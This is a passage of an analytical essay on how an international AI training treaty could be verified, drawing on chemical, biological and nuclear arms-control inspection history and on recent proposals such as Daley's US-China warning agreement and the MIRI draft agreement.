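Countries can also take milder steps, such as asking the accused country for an explanation, which it must give within 10 days, or inviting OPCW experts to help with an investigation. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have invited OPCW help. Russia says it requested technical help in July 2025 over alleged Ukrainian use of chemical weapons, according to *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*, a November 2026 report by the Russian state news agency TASS. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th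 session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, which accuses Russia of habitually using banned chemicals, supports OPCW technical help for Ukrainian-led investigations.

Trapp finds that the OPCW handled compliance problems well until the chemical attacks in Syria, after which its political bodies split along geopolitical lines. With members this divided, they would probably dispute the result of a challenge inspection. The Arms Control Association (2021), a US group that supports arms control treaties, wants members to set a precedent by using the procedure. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by having inspectors make some short-notice visits every year, so that nobody would treat a visit as an accusation.

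### How the United States could refuse

Wasil and colleagues write that a member cannot refuse a challenge inspection, which is a fair reading of the convention. But the 1998 U.S. law implementing the convention (codified in Title 22 of the U.S. Code) lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests.

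The convention lets a host country cover equipment and negotiate access to rooms, but gives it no right to turn inspectors away. Countries generally can't use their own laws to excuse breaking a treaty, so a president who refused an inspection would be acting legally under US law but putting the United States in breach of the convention. Nobody has requested an inspection there, so this conflict has never arisen in practice. But any government that expected an AI treaty to open American military data centres would have to consider that Congress might write the same power to refuse inspections into the law implementing it.

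Contractors have their own protections. The U.S. *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* lets the owner or operator of a site withhold consent to an inspection "for any reason or no reason". If consent is withheld, the government needs a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection, and must show a judge probable cause to believe someone has broken the law. An FBI agent accompanies every inspection team. If the same rules applied to AI, a company that trained models for the Pentagon could make foreign inspectors wait for a court, which might require better evidence than the accuser was willing to reveal.

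The act also bars sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad, as the Senate had demanded. This protects American secrets, but a country that accuses the United States of a violation has to trust an analysis done there. The equivalent for AI would be a rule against taking copies of training logs and model weights out of the host country. Such a rule would reduce the risk of theft, and inspectors could accept it if they could check the computers they used for the analysis.

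### The biological weapons protocol that failed

The United States accepted these inspections for chemical weapons but rejected a weaker system for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans such weapons but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union violated it with a huge secret programme. Wasil and colleagues note that the programme came to light through defectors.

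From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. Countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and plants and received short visits, and a new organisation could have investigated suspected violations. In July 2001, when the delegations had a full draft, the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, told them that the United States could not support it, even with changes, and the talks collapsed.

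The United States made three main arguments against the protocol. The protocol would not catch cheats, because almost any modern biology laboratory could be used for weapons work and a violator could hide the evidence quickly. Visits would endanger military secrets and companies' confidential information. The protocol could also weaken controls on exports of sensitive equipment. Wasil and colleagues emphasise the concern about proprietary information.

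Critics suspected that the government also wanted to protect its own research. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed secret American projects to study biological weapons for defence, one of which had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The government said the work was legal. Inspectors might have agreed, but they would have learned a great deal about the research while checking it.

For inspectors, AI training is more like biology than chemical weapons because the same equipment can do lawful or forbidden work. A fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a computing cluster can train a medical model or one that plans cyberattacks. Sarin has almost no civilian use, so finding a tank of it is strong evidence of a violation. When equipment has both uses, inspectors have to look more closely at what the host is doing, which exposes more of its secrets. The objections the US raised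 in 2001 to a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention would apply at least as strongly to an AI treaty.

### A suspected training cluster on an air base

Scher and colleagues include challenge inspections in their draft AI agreement. Suppose an AI treaty copied the chemical weapons rules unchanged and required governments to declare every large training cluster. One country suspects another of training a frontier model on 2,000 H100 chips hidden in a hangar on an air base.

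The host's simplest response would be to pause the run and resume it after the inspectors left. It could save the weights, delete the logs and shut the cluster down within hours. Someone could carry the weights out on a small drive, since the rules don't allow inspectors to search people leaving the base. If the cluster stayed off from the first notice until the team left, the host would lose about eight and a half days, which is a short delay in a 58-day run.

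The host could also move the chips. They would fill 250 servers of eight chips each. At about 130 kilograms per server, the load would weigh roughly 32 tonnes and fit in a few lorries. The host doesn't have to start recording vehicles until 24 hours after it receives notice, and inspectors may not be at the perimeter until 24 hours after that. A well-prepared crew might empty the hangar before anyone started recording traffic, although a satellite could spot the lorries.

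Removing the hangar's power and cooling equipment would be much harder. The servers alone could draw about 2.5 megawatts, so the hangar would need heavy cables, transformers and large cooling units. An inspector who found these beside rows of empty racks would have good reason to think a cluster had been there. But the host could say it was an ordinary server room awaiting new equipment, and nothing left in the hangar would show that anyone had trained a model.

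If the chips were still in place, inspectors could determine within the 84 hours whether the base had a large undeclared cluster. They could count the racks, measure the power supply and look at the cabling between servers. The host could cover everything else in the hangar and open a few randomly chosen servers to show which chips they contained. If there was no cluster, the host could prove it by letting inspectors look inside the hangar. Managed access suits this question well because the answer depends on large physical objects.

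Such an inspection would reveal little about what the cluster had been doing. The host could log off the computers, and it would have good military reasons to protect the files containing the most revealing evidence. Electricity records might show that the hangar had used about 3,500 megawatt-hours over 58 days, but the host could reply that the chips had only been running a finished model. The host would have to offer some evidence for that claim, but there is no established method for doing so.

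How well the procedure worked would therefore depend on what the treaty banned. If possessing an undeclared cluster were itself a violation, inspectors could establish the violation by finding one. If the treaty allowed military clusters and restricted only what they trained, inspectors could confirm that a cluster existed, which the host had never denied, but not what it had trained.

The timetable would also have to change, because five days is ample time to erase training logs. An AI treaty could require access within a day and oblige the host to preserve its logs as soon as it receives notice. But hosts use the waiting time to cover lawful secrets, so a military with one day instead of five would probably refuse access to more rooms.

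### Inspections without an accuser

Even a faster procedure would be useless if no government dared to invoke it. Researchers connected with the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden have proposed inspections triggered by data. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015.

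In treaties between two countries, the parties' own inspectors did the work in 95 percent of cases, and an international institution did it in 4.9 percent. In treaties with more members, institutions supplied the inspectors in 47.4 percent of cases. The researchers who compared these treaties argue that hundreds of countries can't easily organise inspections of one another, and that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

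Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as countries inspecting each other did. But all 10 clauses against interfering with satellites and other national technical means, and all seven bans on hiding things from them, were in two-country treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that an AI treaty with many members should protect these national means too, which would be new.

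These figures describe what negotiators wrote into treaties, but don't show which mechanisms caught violations. The two-country treaties were largely Cold War nuclear weapons agreements, and they differ from the others in many ways besides the number of parties. The analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026. It offers reasonable support for giving a large AI treaty its own inspectorate, but little evidence about whether that inspectorate could get onto a military base.

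The proposed organisation would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with readings that operators volunteered. If the data showed unexplained computing, an inspection would follow automatically, without any government having to make an accusation. For example, the organisation would send a team if electricity use near an air base rose by 3 megawatts soon after a shipment of 2,000 chips disappeared from the export records. Governments could still request inspections, and the largest declared facilities would receive routine ones.

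Andersson Sundén and colleagues want automatic triggers for inspections because, they say, countries don't request challenge inspections of violators protected by a great power. Syria, which Russia protected, is one example. But nobody has requested a challenge inspection of a country without such a protector either, so fear of great powers can't be the whole explanation. Automatic triggers would also help with some of the other causes, since no government would have to reveal its intelligence or risk retaliation.

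The nuclear test ban treaty, one of the models for the proposal, makes inspections harder to start. Governments accepted constant monitoring by its organisation's worldwide network of 337 facilities, but they insisted on deciding when it would lead to an inspection. After a suspicious tremor, a member has to request an inspection, and 30 of the 51 countries on the executive council have to approve it. The treaty has yet to take effect, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

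False alarms are another difficulty. If the organisation checked 1,000 data centres every week and wrongly flagged one check in a thousand, it would order 52 needless inspections a year. A higher threshold would reduce that number but miss smaller or slower training runs. A cheat could also keep its power use steady by running pointless calculations between training runs, so that nothing unusual appeared. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave how to set the triggers to future work. Governments would fight over the threshold, since whoever set it would in effect decide which countries to inspect.

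The organisation would also have the least data on military and intelligence sites, which matter most here. A military can generate its own electricity, build its own data centre and decline to volunteer any readings, and its government may control the grid and export records that the organisation relies on. A rival could also falsify records to trigger an inspection of a base it wanted to learn about. The chemical weapons rules let the Executive Council stop an abusive request. An automatic system would need a similar safeguard, which would make inspections subject to political decisions again.

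Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge further limits to the comparison with arms control. AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability was dangerous, not just whether a substance was present. They would also be hard to hire, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so the organisation would have to keep revising its procedures.

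With an automatic trigger, no country has to accuse another to start an inspection, but the host country must still admit the inspectors. If the warning concerned an American air base, the president could refuse entry under a law like the one Congress passed in 1998. The refusal would at least be public, and it might be more embarrassing because the warning was based on data instead of a rival's accusation. Other governments would still have to decide how to respond.

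## Rival states inspecting each other, from missile plants to AI training

Two rival states can also check each other without an international inspectorate. The United States and the Soviet Union did so for much of the Cold War, first with satellites and later with inspectors on the ground. This exposes a military's secrets to only one foreign government, though that government is the one most likely to use them.

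### Three inspections or seven

By 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had spent five years trying to agree on a ban on nuclear tests. They could detect explosions in the atmosphere, underwater and in space from far away. But they could not always distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes using distant seismographs, so someone would have to visit the site to settle a doubtful case.

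Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year. President John F. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, asked for seven, down from about twenty, in a joint letter that the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963) reproduces. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number first and leave the procedures for later, but Kennedy and Macmillan doubted that anyone could agree on a number before knowing how an inspection would work.

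Khrushchev often argued that more than three inspections would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history of the talks. A misunderstanding worsened the dispute. After two conversations without an interpreter, Soviet officials believed the US negotiator, Arthur Dean, would accept two to four inspections a year. Dean said he had suggested eight to ten.

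When the talks moved to Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of three inspections. The negotiators then left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. They finished within ten days, and both superpowers went on testing underground. An AI agreement negotiated in this way might cover what governments can watch from outside, such as chip exports and new data centres, and leave out training.

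### Watching from outside

National technical means are a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing. Verification of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, and of the agreement on offensive missiles that accompanied it, relied on these alone. Article XII of the treaty required each side "not to interfere" with the other's national technical means and banned deliberate concealment that would impede them. Neither side was allowed to blind the other's satellites as they passed over its missile fields, or to put up covers to hide new silos, but neither had to change its ordinary building practices. START, a 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, went further and banned most encryption of the data that missiles transmit during test flights.

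Better satellites helped make the 1972 agreements possible. Talks on freezing missile numbers had failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, credit improved surveillance for the later success. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point to a change in the missiles. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for spacecraft and weapons. By the early 1970s, its missiles stood in hardened silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites, so analysts could tell them apart in photographs.

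AI training offers no such visible difference, since a satellite can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are doing. A rule against interference would still be worth having, because it could forbid states from disguising cooling units or jamming satellites passing over their data centres, so that rivals could at least count the large sites.

### Thirteen years at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellites alone could not verify the ban because the missiles were small and carried on mobile launchers. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place. American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors would see in US factories, including stealth technology, and concluded that they could not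 accept their own proposal.

The final treaty focused on what left the factories. A plant at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and continued to assemble the SS-25, a longer-range missile that it allowed. One stage of the SS-25 looked similar from the outside to a stage of the SS-20. The treaty therefore let the United States monitor the plant's exits continuously for thirteen years, and gave Soviet inspectors the same right at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah.

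From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors at a time lived beside the Votkinsk plant. They could not enter the assembly halls, but when a vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile came out, they could measure its load and X-ray part of the missile inside its canister. They could also have up to eight canisters opened each year. The scan distinguished an SS-25 from an SS-20 without revealing much about how either worked. But in March 1990, during a dispute over the scanner, the plant sent out a few missiles unscanned.

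The Soviet military had long resisted inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, the political leadership eventually decided that the generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence, and that revealing these to inspectors might be embarrassing but would not help a rival win a war.

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as planned, though START kept American monitors at Votkinsk until 2009. Vaynman and Volpe see the time limit as a way to reduce the long-term risk of spying. The limit also left the two countries dependent on their own intelligence to check compliance with the INF Treaty. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

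Votkinsk is the best precedent for checking one activity at a secret site without seeing the rest, but it depended on missiles being too large to leave except through the gate. A trained model can leave on a pocket-sized drive or through a cable. Monitors at the gate of a military data centre could count the chips going in and notice if any were moved out, but they would not learn which models the chips had trained.

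### The end of US-Russian inspections

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

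New START expired in February 2026 with no successor. Inspections had already stopped by then, but the expiry ended the legal right of the United States and Russia to inspect each other's long-range weapons. It also ended the treaty's ban on interfering with satellites, although both countries can still watch each other from space.

Under any arrangement between two rivals, inspections stop when relations break down, which is when each most wants to know what the other is doing. An international body can also lose access, as the IAEA has in Iran and North Korea, but it keeps its staff, its records and its access to other countries.

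### Why proof of compliance exposes weakness

The main reason states give for refusing inspections is the fear that inspectors will spy. Coe and Vaynman argue that this fear explains why arms control is rare in general. The access that lets one state confirm that another is complying may also show it how to attack or outcompete that state.

After 1991, Iraq obstructed inspections most at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of its Special Security Office. American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons. The Special Security Office had concealed the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow. Inspectors who searched its files for evidence of weapons could also have learned how to reach him. By 2003 Iraq had no such weapons, but allowing the full access that would have proved this might have led to Saddam's death.

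A state may oppose inspections to hide weakness as well as strength. In the early 1930s, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. Inspections would have revealed to the French that Britain could not keep its promise to help defend France.

Coe and Vaynman's argument comes down to an inequality:

**least transparency needed to detect cheating ≤ most transparency a state can safely allow**

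The left side depends on how tempting it is to cheat. In a simplified version of their formula, which ignores the lower value of future gains, a state will keep its promise if

**[p + t(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − c**

Here *p* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and *t* is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the benefit of the agreement, which the state would lose if caught. *G* is the gain from success, and *c* is the cost of trying.

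If *p* is 10 percent, *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *c* is 1, the other side needs at least a 22 percent chance of detecting the effort in each period. If the effort is twice as likely to succeed, the required chance rises to 63 percent. A state that could finish a secret training run quickly would therefore need closer monitoring than one that needed years.

The right side of the inequality is the most access a state can safely allow. Beyond that point, its rival would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the agreement. The limit is lower when the site holds other secrets. If inspections revealed nothing useful to the rival, a state could open everything, and an agreement would be possible however great the temptation to cheat. Fear of cheating therefore cannot by itself explain the lack of agreements.

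The formula probably makes an AI agreement look easier than it would be. It assumes that both states gain by avoiding the cost of arming, but AI training also produces civilian goods. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that their model leaves out the cost of restricting civilian activity. If limiting training were very expensive for each economy, *S* would shrink and the states would need closer monitoring to deter cheating.

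An international inspectorate could in theory avoid the problem by reporting only whether a state had complied. But both rivals would have to trust it to report cheating and keep out spies. UNSCOM, the UN's inspectorate in Iraq, failed to keep out American intelligence.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and that states have tolerated foreign inspectors near sensitive equipment. He concludes that secrecy concerns about AI could become manageable too, if engineers first develop secure, private and affordable ways to check chips. Until then, the nuclear record shows only that states will sometimes accept this kind of risk.

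### Where AI computing falls

Vaynman and Volpe explain that inspection is a bigger problem for some technologies than others, depending on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses are hard to tell apart. If the technology is in use everywhere, inspection becomes more dangerous because inspectors see so much else.

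They applied both questions to 24 military technologies, with these results:

| | Few uses | Embedded in many activities |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and tanks: agreements that rely on satellites, spies or limited inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites: almost no agreements |

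Anti-satellite weapons show how an agreement fails when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspections could expose other secrets. In the late 1970s Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, since a craft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one. The United States said the shuttle was civilian and struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to check. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the necessary inspections could reveal too much about American space systems.

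Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the same category and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. This is a forecast rather than a finding of their study, which excluded components such as microprocessors. They suggest that governments instead regulate how states use AI, but they acknowledge that this would expose violations only after the damage was done.

A treaty that bans military AI training but allows civilian training would be hard to verify, because the chips and most of the training program may be identical. A treaty that covers every training run above a certain size, whoever orders it, would be easier to verify. Inspectors would need to tell a large training run from other computing, which is difficult but doesn't require them to know what the model is for. Coe and Vaynman note that the powers could have avoided a similar problem between the world wars by banning all motor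 vehicles, though the economic cost might have been too high.

The same data centre may serve a company's customers, an intelligence agency and a weapons laboratory, so an inspector checking one user's work may learn about the others. Governments could reduce this risk by keeping large training runs in buildings used for nothing else, but they could then no longer move chips freely between jobs.

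### A warning agreement between the United States and China

The United States and China already have a dialogue on AI, but it includes no verification. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, asks what a verifiable agreement between them might look like. He presents the agreement as a test case rather than a draft treaty, and it doesn't limit anyone's training.

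Each country would declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computing on the chips covered by the agreement. An undeclared run above that threshold would be a violation. National law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat run jointly by the two countries would compare these records with chip inventories and other monitoring. If it found a discrepancy, it could request a visit under managed access. The parties would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

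Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and a Chinese ministry secretly starts a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 20,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 percent of peak speed, the run crosses the threshold after about 15 days and finishes after 73. If the secretariat checks records every 30 days, it could notice the discrepancy in the first batch and still have six weeks to act. With 100,000 chips, the same run takes about 15 days, so the records arrive after the model is finished. Daley makes this point himself, and wants monitoring during the run and a rapid procedure for challenges.

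The agreement's wording would cover military runs on the listed chips. But a ministry that ran its own cluster would answer only to its government, so the secretariat would need some independent check on the ministry's records, such as chip sales data. The agreement would also miss fine-tuning on secret reports, because it falls far below any likely threshold.

A warning is easier to accept than a cap because both countries keep the right to train. China could keep trying to catch up, and the United States could stay ahead if it moved faster. Each would also know when the other was about to start a large training run, so it would have less reason to rush its own programme for fear of a surprise.

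In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a country gains less by cheating on a warning agreement, because it wins only surprise, but the agreement is also worth less. If *G* and *S* in the earlier example both fell by half, to 20 and 5, the necessary chance of detection would drop from 22 to 11 percent. If *S* fell to 2 instead, the necessary chance would rise to 44 percent. A warning agreement is therefore easier to police only if both countries place a high value on being warned.

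Daley argues that three warnings from the history of arms control reinforce one another in AI. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, the restrictions leave doubts about its compliance, and politicians in the rival state use those doubts to demand more access.

### Can records show compliance and nothing else?

Daley, following Coe and Vaynman, warns about espionage. To check that a training run stayed below the threshold, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks lie and which sites do national security work.

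Daley's remedy is filterability, meaning that the monitoring system should separate the finding on compliance from all other information and let the inspected state verify what the system collected, kept and passed on. The scanner at Votkinsk did roughly this for missiles. Cryptographic records might do it for chips, but he says it is conjecture whether any system could withstand a hostile state.

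Warning agreements have a particular problem that even perfect filtering would not solve, because the declaration itself can reveal a secret. An inspector at Votkinsk could confirm that a missile was not an SS-20 without learning anything the Soviet Union badly wanted to hide. Daley's agreement requires a declaration that a large training run is about to begin, which may be a classified programme's most important secret. Filtering could hide the model's purpose, data and method, but not the existence and timing of the run. The espionage warning is therefore well founded, and stronger for military runs than for commercial ones, which companies often announce anyway.

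### Does better monitoring make agreement easier?

Coe and Vaynman expect better sensors to help arms control, because a state that can see more from outside needs less access inside. Daley warns that better sensors can also hurt it. AI systems that detect a hidden training run could also infer sensitive information from records that look harmless. Two years of monthly reports might show the timing of a laboratory's experiments and, combined with satellite images and job advertisements, when its next model was due. The inspected state must also consider what its rival could learn from the same records ten years later with better systems.

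These claims conflict less than they seem to. A rival can photograph a data centre whether or not its owner signs an agreement, so better analysis of satellite images doesn't increase what a state reveals by signing, whereas better analysis of the records it hands over does. New technology should therefore favour agreements that countries can verify from outside, as it did in 1972, and might harm those that depend on confidential records, as Daley's does. He gives no historical case in which better monitoring prevented an agreement, so this is the least proven of his warnings.

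His argument that AI would make evasion easier is stronger. A state could spread a run over several companies or countries so that no single record crossed the threshold. More efficient methods would also make the threshold obsolete. If computing needs kept falling threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 10²⁴ in two years, and nobody would have to declare it. Some models also gain new abilities by using more computing while they run, without further training.

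### Who decides how much checking is enough

Daley's last warning, drawn from the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, is that instruments have measurable limits, but politicians decide how much remaining risk to accept. His example is the dispute over three or seven inspections, and the record supports him. The State Department history reports that Kennedy's administration disagreed about how many inspections were necessary. Western governments had also lowered their demand from about twenty inspections to seven, and Khrushchev reduced his offer from three to none.

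Opponents of an agreement can use real uncertainty about how easy it would be to cheat. In the debate over a full nuclear test ban, nobody knew how practical it would be for a state to muffle the tremor from a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. The state would need the right rock and would have to dig out and hide a huge hole. Critics of the ban assumed that this would be easy, and supporters assumed that it would be hard. In an AI agreement, critics could ask whether inspectors would catch a training run split among 50 small sites, and insist on stricter rules so that they would. Each new rule would give rivals more access to each other's data centres and more reason to refuse the agreement.

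Coe and Vaynman doubt that domestic politics is the root of the problem. They argue that if inspections were safe, a state could allow enough of them to satisfy even its rival's hawks. This argument is persuasive if the hawks want certainty about compliance, but less so if they oppose the agreement itself and would demand more no matter what inspectors could see.

Daley suggests that the two countries test monitoring methods together before their positions harden. Teams would try to cheat the system under agreed conditions, and a panel that both sides trusted would publish the error rates while keeping the methods secret. Scientists from many countries spent two decades on similar work before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Daley wants short cycles for AI, perhaps starting with separate national or unofficial exercises. Such tests could show that a feared method of cheating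 was impractical, but governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

### A country that expects to stay ahead

This only works if both countries want an agreement, and the one in the lead may not. Daley accepts that the leader would refuse both a cap and a warning agreement if it believed that the first country to train a certain model would stay ahead for good, perhaps because the model would speed up the development of its successors. A cap would stop the leader from training that model. A warning agreement would let it finish the run but require it to tell its rival when the run was about to begin. The rival could then rush its own programme, try to steal the weights or even attack the data centre. The country behind would welcome the warning but would have little to offer in return.

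The country that is behind has its own reason to refuse a cap. In 1961 the Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin said his country had resumed nuclear tests because the United States was ahead and the Soviet Union could not let it keep that advantage. China could make the same argument against a freeze on AI training.

The American position in 2026 resembles a leader's. Bessent insists on staying ahead, but his government may not expect a permanent lead, and a government less sure of the future might see a warning as insurance.

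A rough calculation shows how a country's confidence in winning the race can determine whether it should sign a warning agreement. Suppose a lasting lead is worth 100 points to a country, and losing the race to a rival's surprise is worth minus 100. If the agreement cut its chance of a lasting lead from 60 to 50 percent and its chance of a disastrous surprise from 20 to 5 percent, it would lose 10 points and gain 15, so it should sign. A more confident country might expect the agreement to cut its chance of a lasting lead from 90 to 75 percent and its chance of a surprise from 5 to 1 percent. It would lose 15 points and gain 4, so it should refuse.

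Leaders have overestimated their country's lead before. After the Second World War, General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a nuclear weapon, but it took four. An AI lead could also be short, since a rival can steal weights and the cost of matching a given model keeps falling. But a government that underestimates its rival will see no need for a warning until the rival has nearly caught up.

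## A draft agreement that covers every large training run

Daley's warning agreement would leave both countries free to train. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs, by governments as well as companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released their draft agreement in November 2025. It aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft has full articles with a commentary on each, so readers can work out what it would require of a military or intelligence site.

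### The limits on training and chips

Each member country would promise not to carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and not to let anyone under its jurisdiction do so. Armies and intelligence agencies are part of the state, so the promise would apply to them even though it doesn't mention them.

Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval. Before starting one, a country would have to open all the training code and data to supervised inspection and report the run to the coalition's technical body, a permanent staff under a director-general. Inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. They would also check that the code used only methods on an approved list, so a military could not use a secret training method in a run of this size. The technical body could pause a run that produced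 worrying results. Nobody would have to report a run below 10²² FLOP.

The draft sets a lower limit for further training of models that existed before the agreement. Many of them took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and anyone can download the weights of some, so the draft lets people keep using them but bans further training above 10²³ FLOP. For a model with 100 billion weights, a defence ministry would reach the reporting level after training on about 17 billion tokens of secret reports, and the ban after about 170 billion. The billion-token job in earlier examples would remain legal and unreported. The draft would therefore do little to limit how armed forces adapt the models they have, although it would stop governments from building much more capable ones.

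Countries would have to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. Three servers of eight H100 chips in one building would count as such a cluster. Within 120 days, each country would have to give the technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantity and serial numbers. Countries would also have to update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

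### How quickly a cluster reaches the limits

Scher and colleagues assume that chips reach 50 percent of their peak rate, rather than the 40 percent in earlier examples. Sixteen H100s would then perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and would take about 15 days to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach 10²⁴. The table repeats the calculation for larger clusters and gives the date by which, according to the draft's appendix, authorities are expected to have registered them.

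| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 days | 4 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 56 hours | 234 days | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 34 minutes | 56 hours | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 minutes | 5.6 hours | Day 1 |

These figures are for 16-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues give times half as long because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast. The draft counts every 8-bit operation in full, so a cluster that switched to 8-bit would reach the legal limits in half the time shown.

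The 16-chip limit makes sense given these numbers. Someone with a small private cluster could reach the reporting level in two weeks, but would have to run the cluster continuously for years to break the ban.

A classified cluster of 10,000 chips could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 56 hours, and could complete 38 runs of that size between two updates of the register. Inspectors would therefore learn very little from scheduled visits about what such a cluster had been doing. They would need to be on site all the time, or leave instruments that the host could not switch off or spoof.

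A run that crosses the legal limit would not necessarily produce a dangerous model. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses a quarter of the computation that trained DeepSeek-R1, and Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows what scale would be dangerous. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the same 10,000 chips would need 234 days, which gives satellites and informants much longer to expose the project, but 100,000 chips would need only 23 days. Better training methods would reduce the computation needed for a dangerous model, so the draft also bans research into more efficient training.

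Permanent monitoring works only at sites that inspectors know about. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be hard to find. The agreement allows 120 days to declare every cluster above the limit, but according to the appendix, the smallest are expected to take two years. A military that hid 1,000 chips could reach the banned level of training in 23 days.

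The appendix suggests using sales records to find state projects, on the grounds that even classified programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels. But it estimates that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and those chips would be missing from official records.

Informants might be more useful. The draft would protect officials and contractors who reported a secret project, void their confidentiality agreements and offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues include these protections partly because foreign intelligence services may be unable to see inside military facilities. Today, an intelligence officer who revealed a classified cluster would normally be committing a serious crime. Governments would have to change their secrecy laws, and they might see the offer of asylum as an invitation for their staff to spy for a rival.

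### What military and intelligence sites would have to accept

The draft has no military exemption, but under Article VII the technical body would adapt its checks on chip use to how likely a site was to do AI work and how sensitive it was for national security. Sensitive sites could have more automatic instruments and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. The commentary acknowledges that militaries and intelligence agencies "may not want any monitoring" of their data centres, some of which have nothing to do with AI. The technical body would still have to verify that nobody was using these data centres for prohibited training.

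The United States, for example, would have to declare the computers that simulate nuclear warheads and let the technical body monitor them, because every supercomputer counts as a covered cluster. The check might be fairly simple, because such simulations rely heavily on 64-bit arithmetic, whereas AI training mostly uses 16-bit or less. The draft allows limits on numerical precision for this purpose. An intelligence agency running a language model on intercepted messages would be harder to accommodate, because its chips would be doing AI work.

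The concession might not help much in the early years. Scher and colleagues think a chip's owner could probably bypass today's remote monitoring, and they expect secure methods built into the chips to take two to five years to develop. Until then, an agency that refused foreign inspectors on site might have to shut down its cluster. By contrast, Uppsala University (2026) concludes from past treaties that continuous remote monitoring should be the main layer, with on-site inspection as the backstop. A military would prefer that order, but it depends on secure methods that don't exist yet.

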